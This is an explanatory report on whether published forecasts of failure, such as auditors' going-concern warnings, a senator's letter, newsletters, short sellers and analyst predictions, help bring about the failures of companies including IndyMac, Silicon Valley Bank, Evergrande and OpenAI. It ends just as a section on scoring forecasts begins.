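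Publication does seem to matter in the 154 of the 420 cases where the auditor mentioned both financing problems and poor financial performance. After allowing for other differences between the companies, Geiger and Kumas found that institutions sold shares in these companies at about the same rate as in the others before the opinion, but sold significantly more in the two months after it. These investors apparently expected a warning, but not such serious wording. Their selling harms a company only if the company needs new money or the falling price frightens its lenders.

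### Auditors who hold back

If a client goes bankrupt without a warning, its investors may sue the auditor, whereas the auditor faces much less legal risk if it issues a warning and the client survives. But an auditor can also lose a client by issuing a warning. Belgian companies have to hire an audit firm for three years at a time, and *Going-Concern Opinions, Auditor Switching, and the Self-Fulfilling Prophecy Effect* reports that they were four times as likely to switch firms at the end of the term if they received a warning in the final year rather than in the first two.

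Papakostas and colleagues sketch a model in which an auditor who cares only about the cost of being wrong warns more often if she accounts for the chance that her warning will itself cause a failure. Suppose a company has a 10% chance of failing without a warning and a 30% chance with one. A missed bankruptcy costs the auditor 8 and a false alarm costs 1. If she ignores the effect of her warning, she expects a warning to cost 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and silence to cost 0.1 × 8 = 0.8, so she stays silent. If she takes the effect into account, the expected cost of a warning falls to 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 because the company is less likely to survive and show that she was wrong, so she issues the warning.

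In a laboratory experiment reported in *Going-concern judgments* (Matsumura, Subramanyam and Tucker, 2003), volunteers played auditors and clients. Auditors told clients whether they expected the business to survive and which opinion they planned to give, and clients could try to avoid a warning by switching auditors. When a warning could itself cause the client to fail, auditors issued fewer warnings and clients switched more often, especially if the auditors' evidence was a poor guide to the client's survival. Matsumura and colleagues had predicted both results from a game-theoretic model. The auditors may have held back to avoid losing clients rather than out of kindness. The experiment can't show how often real auditors hold back, since they, unlike the volunteers, face lawsuits and professional discipline.

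Companies also look for auditors who are less likely to warn, a practice known as opinion shopping. The American Accounting Association describes a study that estimated that 57% of the companies in its sample did this. Of these, 16% received a going concern opinion, compared with 28% of the others. This may be partly because the companies that shopped were healthier, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

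This reluctance distorts the evidence on whether warnings cause bankruptcies. Suppose 100 companies are in serious trouble. Forty have a 50% chance of failing with or without a warning. The other 60 have a 10% chance without a warning and a 30% chance with one. If auditors warned all 100, about 38 would fail, about 12 of them because of the warnings.

Now suppose the auditors can tell the two groups apart and don't warn the 60 because they fear that warnings would bankrupt some of them. Of the 40 companies they warn, 20 fail, and so do 6 of the other 60. The warnings caused none of these failures, but in the published record they seem to make failure five times as likely, because half of the warned companies went bankrupt and only a tenth of the unwarned ones did. The auditors also look more accurate than if they had warned everyone, because 50% of their warnings came before a bankruptcy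 instead of 38%.

A researcher who could see the auditors' files would find that the 40 companies were in such bad shape that the warnings made no difference to them. She might then wrongly conclude that warnings are harmless and that auditors should issue them more freely. But a warning to any of the other 60 would triple its risk of failure. Papakostas and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. They say it is unclear whether auditors try to avoid causing failures, and that the study's estimates measure the effect of opinions as auditors issue them now. The effect could be larger if a new rule or a wave of lawsuits pushed auditors into warning the companies they currently spare.

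## What happens when analysts, short sellers or the press predict a collapse?

Predictions from a senator, a newsletter writer or a short seller can't trigger clauses in loan contracts, as those from a rating agency or an auditor can, so they do harm only if people with money in the company act on them. The response varies widely. The American bank IndyMac closed 15 days after a senator wrote a worried letter about it in 2008, and Silicon Valley Bank closed 15 days after a newsletter called it insolvent in 2023. The Chinese property developer Evergrande defaulted nine years after a short seller called it insolvent.

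### IndyMac, 2008

In March 2008, the Californian savings bank IndyMac had 32 billion dollars of assets and 19 billion of deposits, according to *The FDIC's Role in the Monitoring of IndyMac Bank* (2009), by the Office of Inspector General of the FDIC, which insures deposits at American banks. On 26 June, Charles Schumer, a New York senator on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to the bank's regulators, and his letter became public. He warned that "a significant move by IndyMac's depositors to redeem their deposits" could be disastrous for the bank, the Californian broadcaster KPBS (2008) reported.

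Schumer predicted only what would happen if depositors withdrew their money, but anyone who read his forecast had a reason to withdraw before others did.

Withdrawals were small at first. HousingWire reported that IndyMac disclosed withdrawals of about $100 million, or about half of 1% of its deposits, on the Friday and Saturday after the letter. The bank hoped that the trouble would soon pass, but in early July it warned investors that withdrawals were still high. Its share price dropped, which scared more depositors into leaving, according to KPBS.

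The Office of Thrift Supervision, IndyMac's main regulator, closed the bank on 11 July 2008. Its *OTS Closes IndyMac Bank and Transfers Operations to FDIC* (2008) put withdrawals at more than 1.3 billion dollars in 11 business days and named the run as the immediate cause of the closure. The regulator accepted that IndyMac was already in distress, but argued that Schumer's letter had taken away the time the bank needed to find new investors or a buyer. Schumer answered that he had revealed nothing new and that the administration was "blaming the fire on the person who called 9-1-1", according to the Sun Journal (2008). His claim to have revealed nothing new is a weaker defence than it sounds, because a public letter can start a run without new information.

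The US Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of IndyMac Bank, FSB* (2009) puts the withdrawals at 1.55 billion dollars, about 8% of deposits. It concludes that the run affected the timing of the failure, but that the underlying cause was the unsafe way the bank operated. IndyMac often lent without checking borrowers' incomes or assets, and stayed profitable as long as it could sell the loans to other investors. When that market collapsed in late 2007, IndyMac was left with 10.7 billion dollars of loans it could not sell. By May 2008, borrowers were at least 90 days behind on 12.2% of its riskier mortgages.

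IndyMac's funding was also fragile. It had only 33 branches, so it relied on brokered deposits, which brokers place with banks on behalf of savers. It increased these from about 1.5 billion dollars to 6.9 billion between August 2007 and March 2008. The FDIC noted in an April analysis that 12 billion dollars of IndyMac's fixed-term deposits would mature within six months. By not renewing them, savers could have withdrawn eight times as much as they did in the run.

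The regulator's best argument was that investors had been ready to rescue the bank until the letter scared them off. One of its officials named a firm that had discussed putting in about 1 billion dollars. The firm's managing principal told the inspector general that it had never been seriously interested and that the letter had not affected its decision. In any case, the FDIC had calculated in March that IndyMac needed 2 to 3.5 billion dollars to avoid failing.

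The size of the losses also makes it hard to blame the run for IndyMac's failure. The FDIC estimated that the failure would cost its insurance fund 10.7 billion dollars. Even if IndyMac had met the withdrawals by selling loans for half of what they were worth, it would have lost only 1.55 billion dollars, about a seventh of the total. Some of the rest probably came from closing the bank and from the continued fall in house prices, but it is hard to see how these could explain enough of the loss for the bank to have been sound before the run.

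The Office of Thrift Supervision also had an interest in blaming a senator, because it had rated IndyMac as fundamentally sound until January 2008 and had taken no enforcement action until June. The list of problem banks it gave the inspector general that month did not include IndyMac. IndyMac would very probably have failed without the letter, though perhaps some months later.

### Silicon Valley Bank, 2023

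Silicon Valley Bank had assets of about 212 billion dollars and served about half of America's venture-backed technology and life sciences companies. On 22 February 2023, the Financial Times article *Silicon Valley Bank profit squeeze in tech downturn attracts short sellers* (Kinder, McCrum and colleagues, 2023) reported that the bank had put 91 billion dollars into long-term bonds that were now worth only 76 billion. The loss of 15 billion was almost as much as the bank's stock market value of 17 billion.

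The next day, Byrne Hobart, who writes the newsletter The Diff, told his readers that the bank had been "technically insolvent last quarter" if its assets were valued at market prices. Evan Armstrong, another newsletter writer, said nearly every venture capitalist he knew read The Diff (Mollman, 2023, *The first social media bank run?*). Within a day, a Twitter user told Hobart that his newsletter might cause a run.

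Little changed for nearly two weeks. The Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, a chapter of its review of the failure, notes that the share price was fairly stable until 8 March. On 1 March, 12 share analysts rated the bank a "buy", 11 a "hold" and one a "sell". The credit rating agencies had not changed their ratings. Short sellers had been increasing their bets against the bank since April 2022, but most depositors stayed. Customers were withdrawing more than they deposited, mainly because start-ups were spending their cash and raising less.

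Hobart's arithmetic was right, and Stratechery's *The End of Silicon Valley (Bank)* agreed that the bank had been technically insolvent for months. The consequences depended on the depositors. The bonds were safe and would repay 91 billion dollars if the bank held them to maturity, but they yielded only 1.64%, or about 1.5 billion a year. If depositors kept their money in the bank at almost no interest, it could wait for the bonds to mature. If it had to pay 4% to keep the deposits, it would pay 3.6 billion a year in interest and lose about 2.1 billion a year on the bonds. If depositors withdrew their money, it would have to sell the bonds and take the whole 15 billion loss at once.

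On 8 March, Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had sold 21 billion dollars of other securities at an after-tax loss of 1.8 billion and planned to raise 2.25 billion from investors. Silvergate, a smaller Californian bank that served the cryptocurrency industry, said the same day that it was closing down. Newcomer's *Panic Erupts As Venture Capitalists Tell Startups to Abandon Silicon Valley Bank* reported that by Thursday 9 March, venture capitalists were phoning founders to warn them "not to be last in line at a bank run". Depositors withdrew over 40 billion dollars that day, nearly a quarter of all deposits, and the managers expected them to withdraw over 100 billion more on Friday. In 2008, depositors had taken 16 days to withdraw 19 billion from Washington Mutual, then the largest American bank ever to fail. California's regulator closed the bank on Friday morning.

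Armstrong thought the newsletter might have caused all of this by making venture capitalists watch the bank so closely that its announcement alarmed them. This is possible, but there is little evidence for it. Venture capitalists would have seen the announcement anyway, and in its account of the failure the Federal Reserve mentions the Financial Times article as a source of concern but not the newsletter. Neither warning started a run by itself.

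The main Federal Reserve review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure blames the bank's managers for failing to control its risks and Federal Reserve supervisors for acting too slowly. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. About 94% of its deposits were above the federal insurance limit, compared with 41% at other large banks. The review links the speed of the run to social media and to a close network of investors and technology firms that withdrew their money together.

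It is harder to say whether the bank would have survived without the run. Barr (2025), the Federal Reserve official who oversaw the response, said in the speech *Managing Financial Crises* that the bank "was not viable" on the Friday morning. But by then depositors had withdrawn 40 billion dollars in a day and the bank expected them to withdraw far more, so this is weak evidence of its condition a week earlier. If depositors had stayed and investors had bought the new shares, it might have survived as a smaller, less profitable bank. Some of its customers' backers seem to have wished for that. After it closed, more than 100 investment firms signed a statement of support, and Hemant Taneja, who runs one of them, said that investors should have told companies to withdraw only enough to cover three to six months of operating costs.

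On Sunday 12 March, the government promised to protect every depositor at Silicon Valley Bank and at Signature Bank, which had also failed. The Federal Reserve offered other banks loans against their bonds at face value. Barr reports that the wider run then subsided. First Republic, another Californian bank, had lost nearly 20% of its deposits in one day. It survived for a while because rival banks deposited 30 billion dollars with it, but it failed on 1 May. Stopping a run can save a bank that is only short of cash, but First Republic also had large losses, which became apparent as its depositors left.

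### How much did Twitter add?

Comparing many banks can help show whether social media made the run worse, which a single bank can't show. Cookson, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst*, collected 5.4 million tweets about American banks, posted between January 2020 and 13 March 2023. They ranked the banks by how much people had tweeted about them before the run, so that the run couldn't affect the ranking. They had no daily figures for deposits, so they measured how badly the run hit each bank by the fall in its share price between 1 and 14 March.

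In the first version of the study by Cookson and colleagues, the third of banks with the most tweets lost 6.6 percentage points more of their stock market value than other banks. In the version revised in August 2025, the difference was 4.3 points. The effect was strongest at banks that were already weak, which had large unrealised losses on their bonds and many uninsured deposits. In the 2023 version, the shares of weak banks fell by about 30% if people tweeted about them a lot and by about 15% if they didn't. Heavily discussed banks also lost more uninsured deposits over the quarter.

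The banks' bond losses had been public for months, but weak banks' shares began to do worse than others, hour by hour, only from 9 a.m. on 9 March. From then on, a burst of tweets about a bank predicted further falls in its share price over the following hours, even after allowing for how the shares had already moved. Nearly all of the tweets from before the run had no effect on the conversation during it. People went back to a few of them, but retweets of those few rose sharply only after the run had begun. Most readers of an early warning like Hobart's may therefore see it only after the event that seems to confirm it.

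In the 2023 version, Cookson and colleagues reported that negative tweets pushed share prices down within minutes. In the revised version, they found that attention amplified the risk of a run, especially when many people retweeted a message, but negative sentiment did not. If the later finding is right, how gloomy a forecast is may matter less than how many people can see that others are reading it, which would fit the theory of runs.

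The study's main weakness is that banks people tweet about may differ from other banks in other ways. A bank whose customers run start-ups probably gets more tweets, and those customers might also tell each other to withdraw by phone or email. When the researchers counted only tweets from people in the start-up world, the results became stronger. This could mean that Twitter is most dangerous in a close-knit group, or just that this group is quick to withdraw its money.

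### Evergrande, 2012 to 2026

On 21 June 2012, the American short seller Andrew Left published a report on Evergrande through his firm, Citron Research. Evergrande was then China's second-largest developer by sales. Left claimed that it was insolvent and was using "accounting tricks" and fraudulent information to hide this, according to Fortune (2024). The share price fell sharply, and he made about 1.6 million Hong Kong dollars (roughly 200,000 US dollars) by betting against the company. Evergrande said the allegations were false and reported him to the police.

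In August 2016, Hong Kong's Market Misconduct Tribunal ruled that Andrew Left's allegations of insolvency and fraudulent accounting were untrue, and that he had been reckless and negligent in publishing them, the Macau Daily Times reported. Two months later, the tribunal banned him from trading in Hong Kong for five years and ordered him to give up his profit, according to the Securities and Futures Commission's *Market Misconduct Tribunal bans Andrew Left of Citron Research from trading securities* (2016). He appealed twice.

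Meanwhile, lenders kept lending to Evergrande. It defaulted in 2021 with about 300 billion dollars of liabilities, according to Chan (2026), in *China moves to wrap up saga of troubled property giant Evergrande*. A Hong Kong court ordered its liquidation in January 2024. By October 2026, the liquidators had recovered 435.9 million dollars of the roughly 46 billion claimed, less than 1%, according to AsiaOne's *China Evergrande liquidators recover 1% of debt claims* (2026).

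Left's report didn't cause Evergrande's default. A forecast that damages a company's credit should do so while people still remember it, but Evergrande kept borrowing for nine years after the report came out.

It is less clear whether Left was right. In August 2026, a court in Shenzhen sentenced Evergrande's founder, Xu Jiayin, to life in prison. Xinhua's *Chinese court accepts Evergrande's liquidation case* (2026) reports the court's finding that the company inflated its assets and hid liabilities through large-scale fraud between 2016 and 2021. The finding appears to support Left, but the fraud it describes began four years after his report, in the same year that the tribunal ruled against him. Evergrande might have been sound in 2012 and failed because of what it did later, or it might have been unsound all along, since the court's dates don't show that its earlier accounts were honest.

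An insolvent company can also survive for years if people keep lending to it, because it can repay old lenders with new lenders' money. So neither the nine years of survival nor the eventual default proves whether Left was right. A forecast of failure that gives no date has a good chance of coming true eventually. For example, a company with a steady 5% risk of failing each year has a 37% chance of failing within nine years.

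### Can short sellers bring a company down on purpose?

Left profited from the fall in Evergrande's shares, not from its collapse. But under some conditions, short sellers can profit by causing a collapse. The economists Markus Brunnermeier and Martin Oehmke have modelled this "predatory" short selling for financial companies whose short-term lenders limit their borrowing.

Suppose a finance company owes 85 and holds loans worth 100 if it keeps them, but only 80 if it has to sell them at once. Its shares are worth 15. Its lenders will demand repayment if its debt, now 85% of the combined value of its debt and shares, rises above 90%. If short sellers push the value of the shares down to 9, the figure rises to just over 90%. The lenders demand their money, the company sells its loans for 80 and can't repay everyone, and the shares become worthless. The short sellers who sold at 9 make a profit,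 although nothing was wrong with the loans. If they push the shares down only to 10, the lenders stay, the price recovers to 15 and the short sellers lose money.

Suppose instead that the company owed 60, so its shares were worth 40. The short sellers would have to push the share price below 7 before the lenders left. Even then, the forced sale would leave 20 for the shareholders, so anyone who had sold at 6 would have to buy back at 20. In the model, strong companies are safe from this kind of attack, moderately weak ones can survive or fail, and those very close to their lenders' limit always fail.

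The model depends on a link between a company's share price and its lenders, and at many companies that link is weak or absent. Silicon Valley Bank's shares lost half their value between the start of 2022 and February 2023 without causing a run.

Most evidence on the results of short sellers' campaigns concerns share prices. The legal scholar Joshua Mitts examined 1,720 attacks that pseudonymous writers published on medium-sized and large companies between 2010 and 2017. He found that share prices tended to fall and then rebound sharply, which he attributes mainly to manipulative trading by the writers. The rebounds suggest that many of the claims were false or exaggerated and that most of the companies survived. But larger companies are better able to wait for a rebound, so the study is weak evidence about small companies that are running out of money.

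### Magazine columns and social media posts

Favourable stories can have the same short-lived effect. Sant and Zaman (1996), in *Market Reaction To Business Week 'Inside Wall Street' Column*, studied shares mentioned in a weekly BusinessWeek column. More than half of the column's stories quoted an analyst. Shares with a favourable story rose more than the market when the magazine came out, but only if fewer than 20 analysts followed the company. The fewer the analysts, the larger the rise. Over the next six months, these shares did worse than those of similar-sized companies, which cancelled out the gain.

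Sant and Zaman call this a self-fulfilling prophecy, because traders who believed the story pushed up the price. But the effect lasted only a few months, and the companies' businesses apparently hadn't improved. If a gloomy story worked the same way, it would matter most to little-known companies that had to raise money before the price recovered, such as one selling shares the following week. A company with 18 months of cash could ignore it.

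Condie and Moon (2025), in *#Fail*, studied 3,706 American companies that showed signs of financial distress between 2010 and 2018. They used a language model to measure how pessimistic investors' posts about each company were on Twitter and Stocktwits, a similar site for investors, in the 90 days before its audit opinion. Companies that received more pessimistic posts were more likely to fail within a year, even after allowing for their estimated default risk and the amount of short selling.

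The effect is small. A one-standard-deviation rise in pessimism was associated with a 0.06 percentage point increase in the chance of failure, or about 7% of the average rate. Among 10,000 such companies, that would mean roughly 92 failures instead of 86.

Condie and Moon found almost no link between pessimistic posts and auditors' going concern warnings, so the posts seem to contain information that auditors don't use. The warnings were more accurate when the posts agreed with them. Where the posts were in the most pessimistic third, 81% of the companies that received a warning survived the following year, compared with 91% in the least pessimistic third.

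The posts might predict failure because customers, employees and investors notice trouble early. Gloomier posts also predicted credit downgrades and fewer sales of new shares, which could mean that the posts put investors off or that investors and posters had noticed the same problems. The second explanation is less certain because the study's failures include companies that a stock exchange removed for breaking its rules, for example because their share price was too low. If gloomy posts push a share price below the minimum, they help cause an event that the study counts as a failure, even if the business carries on.

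### What separated the cases

IndyMac and Silicon Valley Bank failed quickly because depositors can usually withdraw their money at any time, and by 2023 they could do it from a phone. Evergrande's shareholders could also sell in minutes, but that took no cash out of the company. Its lenders had to wait for their loans to fall due, and by then many were apparently willing to renew.

The banks' financial strength also mattered. Both had large losses relative to their capital, and the bad news was broadly true. This agrees with Correia and colleagues' historical study of American bank runs, in which runs that began with misinformation seldom closed a strong bank.

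The quality of the evidence seems to have mattered less than its source. Hobart and the Financial Times had the best evidence, because anyone could check it against Silicon Valley Bank's published accounts, but depositors mostly ignored them for two weeks. Schumer offered nothing new, but IndyMac's depositors began to withdraw the next day, perhaps because he sat on the Senate banking committee and they assumed he had inside information. Left claimed to have found fraud, but he stood to gain if people believed him, so lenders had good reason to wait for someone more neutral. Silicon Valley Bank's depositors ran after the bank itself announced a loss and asked investors for money, which was harder to dismiss than an outsider's warning.

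Three cases can't show which of these differences mattered most, because the cases differ in all of them. Cookson and colleagues' comparison of many banks is better evidence that public attention does the most harm when a company is already weak and its creditors can withdraw their money. A start-up that depends on investors' money differs from both a bank and a property developer, because a forecast can put investors off at any time before the next funding round.

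## What happened after forecasters said that OpenAI would run out of money?

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had not run out of money by early December 2026. Less than three months after a widely repeated forecast that it would, it raised $122 billion. By autumn, though, it was struggling to raise $20 billion. The forecasts may have contributed a little to that, but other explanations fit the timing better.

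### The forecasts

In November 2025, analysts at the British bank HSBC estimated that OpenAI would be $207 billion short of the money it needed by 2030, according to Fortune (2025). They put the cost of its cloud and AI infrastructure at $792 billion between late 2025 and 2030. OpenAI would have to cover the shortfall with new debt, new equity or extra revenue, and the forecast doesn't predict whether anyone will provide that money. HSBC thought that borrowing might be the hardest of the three, because Oracle and Meta had just unsettled the markets by borrowing heavily to pay for AI.

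Sebastian Mallaby, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, went much further in the New York Times on 13 January 2026. In *This Is What Convinced Me OpenAI Will Run Out of Money* (Mallaby, 2026), he bet that this would happen "over the next 18 months", which means by 13 July 2027. He allowed for new investment but predicted that it would be too little, even if OpenAI broke many of its spending promises and paid for others with its own shares. His forecast was therefore mostly about what investors would do, and those investors could read it.

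Mallaby thought AI would eventually make its developers very profitable, but that OpenAI would run out of cash before then. He thought Microsoft, Amazon or another rich company would probably absorb it. He also described a feedback loop that had helped OpenAI, in which its chief executive, Sam Altman, created excitement by raising money, and the excitement helped him raise more.

The forecast came to seem more authoritative as others repeated it. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI could reportedly run out of cash by mid-2027* attributed it to an analyst who had examined the company's finances, but the spending projections in Mallaby's essay came from earlier press reports.

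Ed Zitron, who writes the newsletter Where's Your Ed At, asked in August 2026 what would happen if OpenAI died. He doubted that its planned stock market listing, the most obvious source of new money, was as certain as people assumed. He also guessed that an executive who left after eight months no longer thought her shares were worth staying for. Tiarsmith (2026), in *What Happens If OpenAI Dies?*, summed up Zitron's view as OpenAI "running out of time", a phrase that gives no date.

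Mallaby may have moved his deadline. According to the description of a July 2026 interview, Prof G Media's *This Is How OpenAI Goes Broke*, he saw "a real chance" that OpenAI would run out of money within the next 18 months. Counted from July, that would extend the deadline to January 2028, but the producers may just have been repeating the wording of his January essay. In April, according to the newsletter Ninzaverse, he had put the chance of bankruptcy at 50%. Only the January essay gives a clear starting date for the 18 months, so July 2027 is the fairest deadline to hold him to.

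### A record round, then a difficult one

Eleven weeks after the essay, OpenAI completed the $122 billion deal, which valued it at $852 billion. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026), Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, and Nvidia and SoftBank agreed to invest $30 billion each. Together, these three companies promised 90% of the total. Amazon made $35 billion of its share conditional on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone.

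This is good but not conclusive evidence against Mallaby's claim that capital markets were unlikely to provide the money. Nvidia and Amazon sell chips and computing power to AI companies, so they have reasons to keep OpenAI going that an ordinary fund doesn't have. The deal had been in the works for months, so it probably began before the essay appeared.

OpenAI filed confidentially in June to list its shares and at first expected to list them in 2026, according to a Financial Times report cited in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026). In September it went back to private investors instead.

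| 2026 | Amount sought | Valuation of OpenAI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | | $852 billion | $122 billion agreed |
| September | $30 billion | At least $1.4 trillion | Demand fell short |
| Late October | About $20 billion | $1.25 trillion | Less than half of the original $30 billion raised |
| Early December | Up to $20 billion | $1.25 trillion | About $11 billion secured, deadline extended |

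How much OpenAI raised is uncertain. 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) cited a CNBC figure of $15 billion on 12 November, while the Financial Times was still reporting about $11 billion on 1 December. OpenAI has postponed its listing to the first half of 2027.

Even the reduced valuation is 47% higher than the one in March. At $1.25 trillion, $20 billion buys 1.6% of the company, compared with about 2.3% at March's valuation. OpenAI could presumably raise the money faster by accepting a lower price, though that would hurt its existing shareholders and look bad just before a listing. So the slow round shows that investors think OpenAI is too expensive, but not that they expect it to fail.

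OpenAI has been spending faster than it planned. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) puts this year's cash burn about 80% above the company's own earlier forecast, with another $40 billion to follow in 2027. In the projection that Mallaby quoted in January, annual cash burn didn't pass $40 billion until 2028. He was right to worry about the spending, which turned out much higher than he said, but he underestimated how much investors would put in.

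OpenAI's own long-term projections are no more optimistic than HSBC's. In a July presentation, it projected that it would spend $278 billion more cash than it generated from 2026 to 2030, according to *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026). This excludes any money from investors, so it isn't directly comparable with HSBC's $207 billion. Subtracting the $122 billion from March and the $11 billion from the autumn leaves about $145 billion that OpenAI still needs by 2030, less whatever cash it had at the start.

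OpenAI has publicly answered such doubts by pointing to its growth. In October 2025, a podcast host asked Altman how a company with reported revenue of $13 billion a year could commit to spending $1.4 trillion, and he replied that revenue was well above $13 billion, according to Fortune (2025). Just over a year later, OpenAI told the Financial Times that its annualised revenue had grown by more than 70% in the third quarter and that it had nearly 100 million paying customers. It expects revenue of $105 billion in 2027, up from $35 billion in 2026.

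### Why raising money became harder

Part of the trouble came from the wider market. Some investors reduced their commitments as AI shares fell, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*. On Friday 30 October, OpenAI's deadline for commitments, the technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 2.9%, to 7.8% below its record of 6 October. Investors also had many other uses for their money. Blakeley (2026), in *OpenAI's doom loop*, says that the biggest technology companies had raised more than $350 billion from bond markets during the year. The falling market doesn't explain everything, though, because Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, raised an enormous sum in the same market.

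Anthropic listed its shares in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. It raised more than $100 billion according to Dina, but *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) gives $81 billion. OpenAI had hoped to finish its own round first, because the two companies draw on similar investors. The listing also gave those investors an awkward comparison, since OpenAI had an operating loss of about $13.5 billion in its latest quarter and Anthropic's was $567 million. An investor in both companies told the Financial Times, "They do not deserve to be within 20 per cent of one another". Anthropic now trades at $1.4 trillion, so that investor would value OpenAI at no more than about $1.1 trillion.

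The listing can't be the original cause, though, because OpenAI had already cut its price and its target in October. By then, investors may have been saving their money for Anthropic, whose plans were public.

OpenAI's revenue correction came at a better time to explain the cuts. In September, according to Landymore, the company told investors that its annualised revenue (a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a year) would be $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than it had told them a month earlier. An investor willing to pay 20 times annualised revenue would value OpenAI at $1.4 trillion if that revenue were $70 billion, but at only $1 trillion if it were $50 billion. On that simple arithmetic, the correction would justify a bigger cut than the one OpenAI made.

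Investors also complained that they couldn't see the company's finances clearly, and they worried about how quickly it was spending cash. These complaints are hard to separate from the revenue correction, because investors who can't check the accounts have to trust the company's summary, and OpenAI had just changed its summary by almost $20 billion. The correction and the fall in AI shares seem to explain most of the trouble in October, and Anthropic's listing probably made the rest of the round harder to fill.

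### Did the forecasts contribute?

None of the investors and advisers quoted by Dina, Faisal or Landymore mentions HSBC, Mallaby or Zitron. They talk about the price, the spending, Anthropic and the state of the market. This is only weak evidence that the forecasts had no effect, because professional investors have little reason to admit that a newspaper essay put them off. An investor may also think a forecast is nonsense and still hold back because others might believe it.

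The timing is better evidence. By October, HSBC's estimate was 11 months old and Mallaby's essay was nine months old, and OpenAI had raised $122 billion since they were published. If the forecasts were going to frighten investors, they should have done so in the spring.

An old forecast can still matter later. Silicon Valley Bank's depositors mostly ignored warnings about its losses until the bank announced that it needed money. Similarly, OpenAI's investors could have remembered Mallaby's essay only when the company corrected its revenue figure, and the forecast might then have made the correction look like part of a pattern. No one has shown that this happened, and it would be very hard to distinguish from investors reacting to the correction alone.

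The forecasts would be most likely to affect wealthy individuals, who have less access to a private company's accounts than large funds do and so depend more on what they read. One adviser told the Financial Times that no wealthy client had expressed interest in the round. Gloomy forecasts may have scared them off, but the clients could equally have thought the price too high or preferred Anthropic's shares.

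News about the funding round may have done more harm than any prediction. When the Financial Times reported that some investors had reduced their commitments, undecided investors learned that others were holding back, which gave them a reason to wait, whatever they thought of the company. The report was presumably accurate, and OpenAI was already in difficulty by then, so the report at most made an existing problem worse.

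The forecasts could also have helped OpenAI by frightening its managers into saving money, but they probably did not. Ninzaverse says that OpenAI closed Sora, its video generator, to save computing power, which is the kind of cut a warning might prompt. But the company's spending then sped up in the second half of the year, and its managers overspent their own budget by 80%.

### Why a sudden run is unlikely

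OpenAI has raised most of its money by selling shares, and shareholders can't withdraw their money the way Silicon Valley Bank's depositors could. An investor who bought in March and now regrets it can only try to sell the shares to someone else.

OpenAI also seems to have few lenders who could demand early repayment. In the spring it had an unused $4.7 billion bank credit line, according to the website Parameter. If worried banks cancelled the line, OpenAI would lose access to only enough money to cover about five weeks of this year's cash burn.

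OpenAI's commitments to buy computing power stretch to 2033, so they don't all fall due together. But they also make it harder for OpenAI to cut spending if money gets short, because it can't scale back as quickly as a company that rents computers by the month. It would have to renegotiate its contracts or break them.

A forecast could still lead to OpenAI's failure in slower ways. The major agencies don't rate its credit, so they can't downgrade it, but borrowing is expensive for the company, and it plans to use debt markets to fund its growth. The more it borrows, and the sooner the loans fall due, the more it will depend on whether lenders expect each other to keep lending.

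Amazon's conditional $35 billion resembles a rating trigger. If pessimism delays the listing and OpenAI doesn't reach the technological milestone, OpenAI doesn't get the money. The resulting gap would equal more than ten months of the cash burn OpenAI expects in 2027 and would give other investors a new reason for pessimism.

Trouble could also reach OpenAI through its partners. Oracle has a large infrastructure deal with OpenAI and has borrowed heavily to pay for its AI spending. In November 2025, HSBC noted a sharp rise in the cost of insuring Oracle's debt with credit default swaps, Fortune reported. A forecast that OpenAI will fail gives Oracle's lenders, who expect repayment on fixed dates, a reason to doubt that Oracle will earn back what it has spent. If they charged Oracle more, it might build data centres more slowly or ask OpenAI for better terms. Mallaby expected the chipmakers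 and data centre builders that supply OpenAI to suffer if it failed, but their lenders could panic well before that.

Customers and staff could leave too. Tiarsmith reports that about a dozen senior leaders had left by August, though they may have left for other reasons. There is less evidence that customers are worried. OpenAI says that its annualised revenue from businesses, the customers with most reason to care whether a supplier will survive, doubled in the third quarter.

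### Will the money last until July 2027?

Press reports don't give OpenAI's cash balance, but they contain enough figures for a rough estimate. Suppose OpenAI started 2026 with no cash, never gets Amazon's $35 billion, and raises no more money after the first $11 billion of the autumn round. It would then have $98 billion for 2026 and 2027. The second column below assumes that OpenAI keeps to its 2027 forecast, and the third that it overshoots by 80% again.

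| In billions of dollars | Burn as forecast | Burn 80% above forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Raised in 2026 | 98 | 98 |
| Burned in 2026 | 45 | 45 |
| Burned from 1 January to 13 July 2027 | 21 | 38 |
| Left on 13 July 2027 | 32 | 15 |

To run out by Mallaby's deadline, OpenAI would have to burn cash in 2027 at a rate of about $100 billion a year, two and a half times what it expects. The calculation leaves out that OpenAI has bought back shares from employees and that the other March investors may not have paid in full yet, which could leave it with less cash. Still, the calculation's assumptions are harsh overall, so the January forecast will probably be wrong about the date.

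The longer-term worry is more reasonable. Under the same assumptions and OpenAI's own forecast, the company would have only $13 billion left at the end of 2027, enough for about four months of spending. It will therefore need new money well before then, and two investors told the Financial Times that it might have to go public at a valuation below $1.25 trillion unless sentiment improves.

The record up to December 2026 fits two explanations about equally well. Forecasters may have correctly predicted that money would get harder to raise but had no influence on events, or their forecasts may have made investors slightly more reluctant. A large effect looks unlikely, given the March funding round and the better explanations for what happened in October. If OpenAI lists its shares in the first half of 2027, it will have to publish audited accounts, and investors will no longer have to rely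 on leaked figures to judge how long its cash will last.

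## How should such forecasts be scored?

Mallaby's forecast about OpenAI will be easy to score because he predicted that the company would run out of cash by a set date. Most careful forecasters give a probability instead. If a company fails after a forecaster gave it a 30% chance of failing, that doesn't show the forecast was bad, so readers can judge her only by scoring many of her forecasts together. Standard scoring methods assume that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. When it does, a forecaster can often get a better score by publishing a number she doesn't believe, or by making the company's future easier to predict.

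### The Brier score

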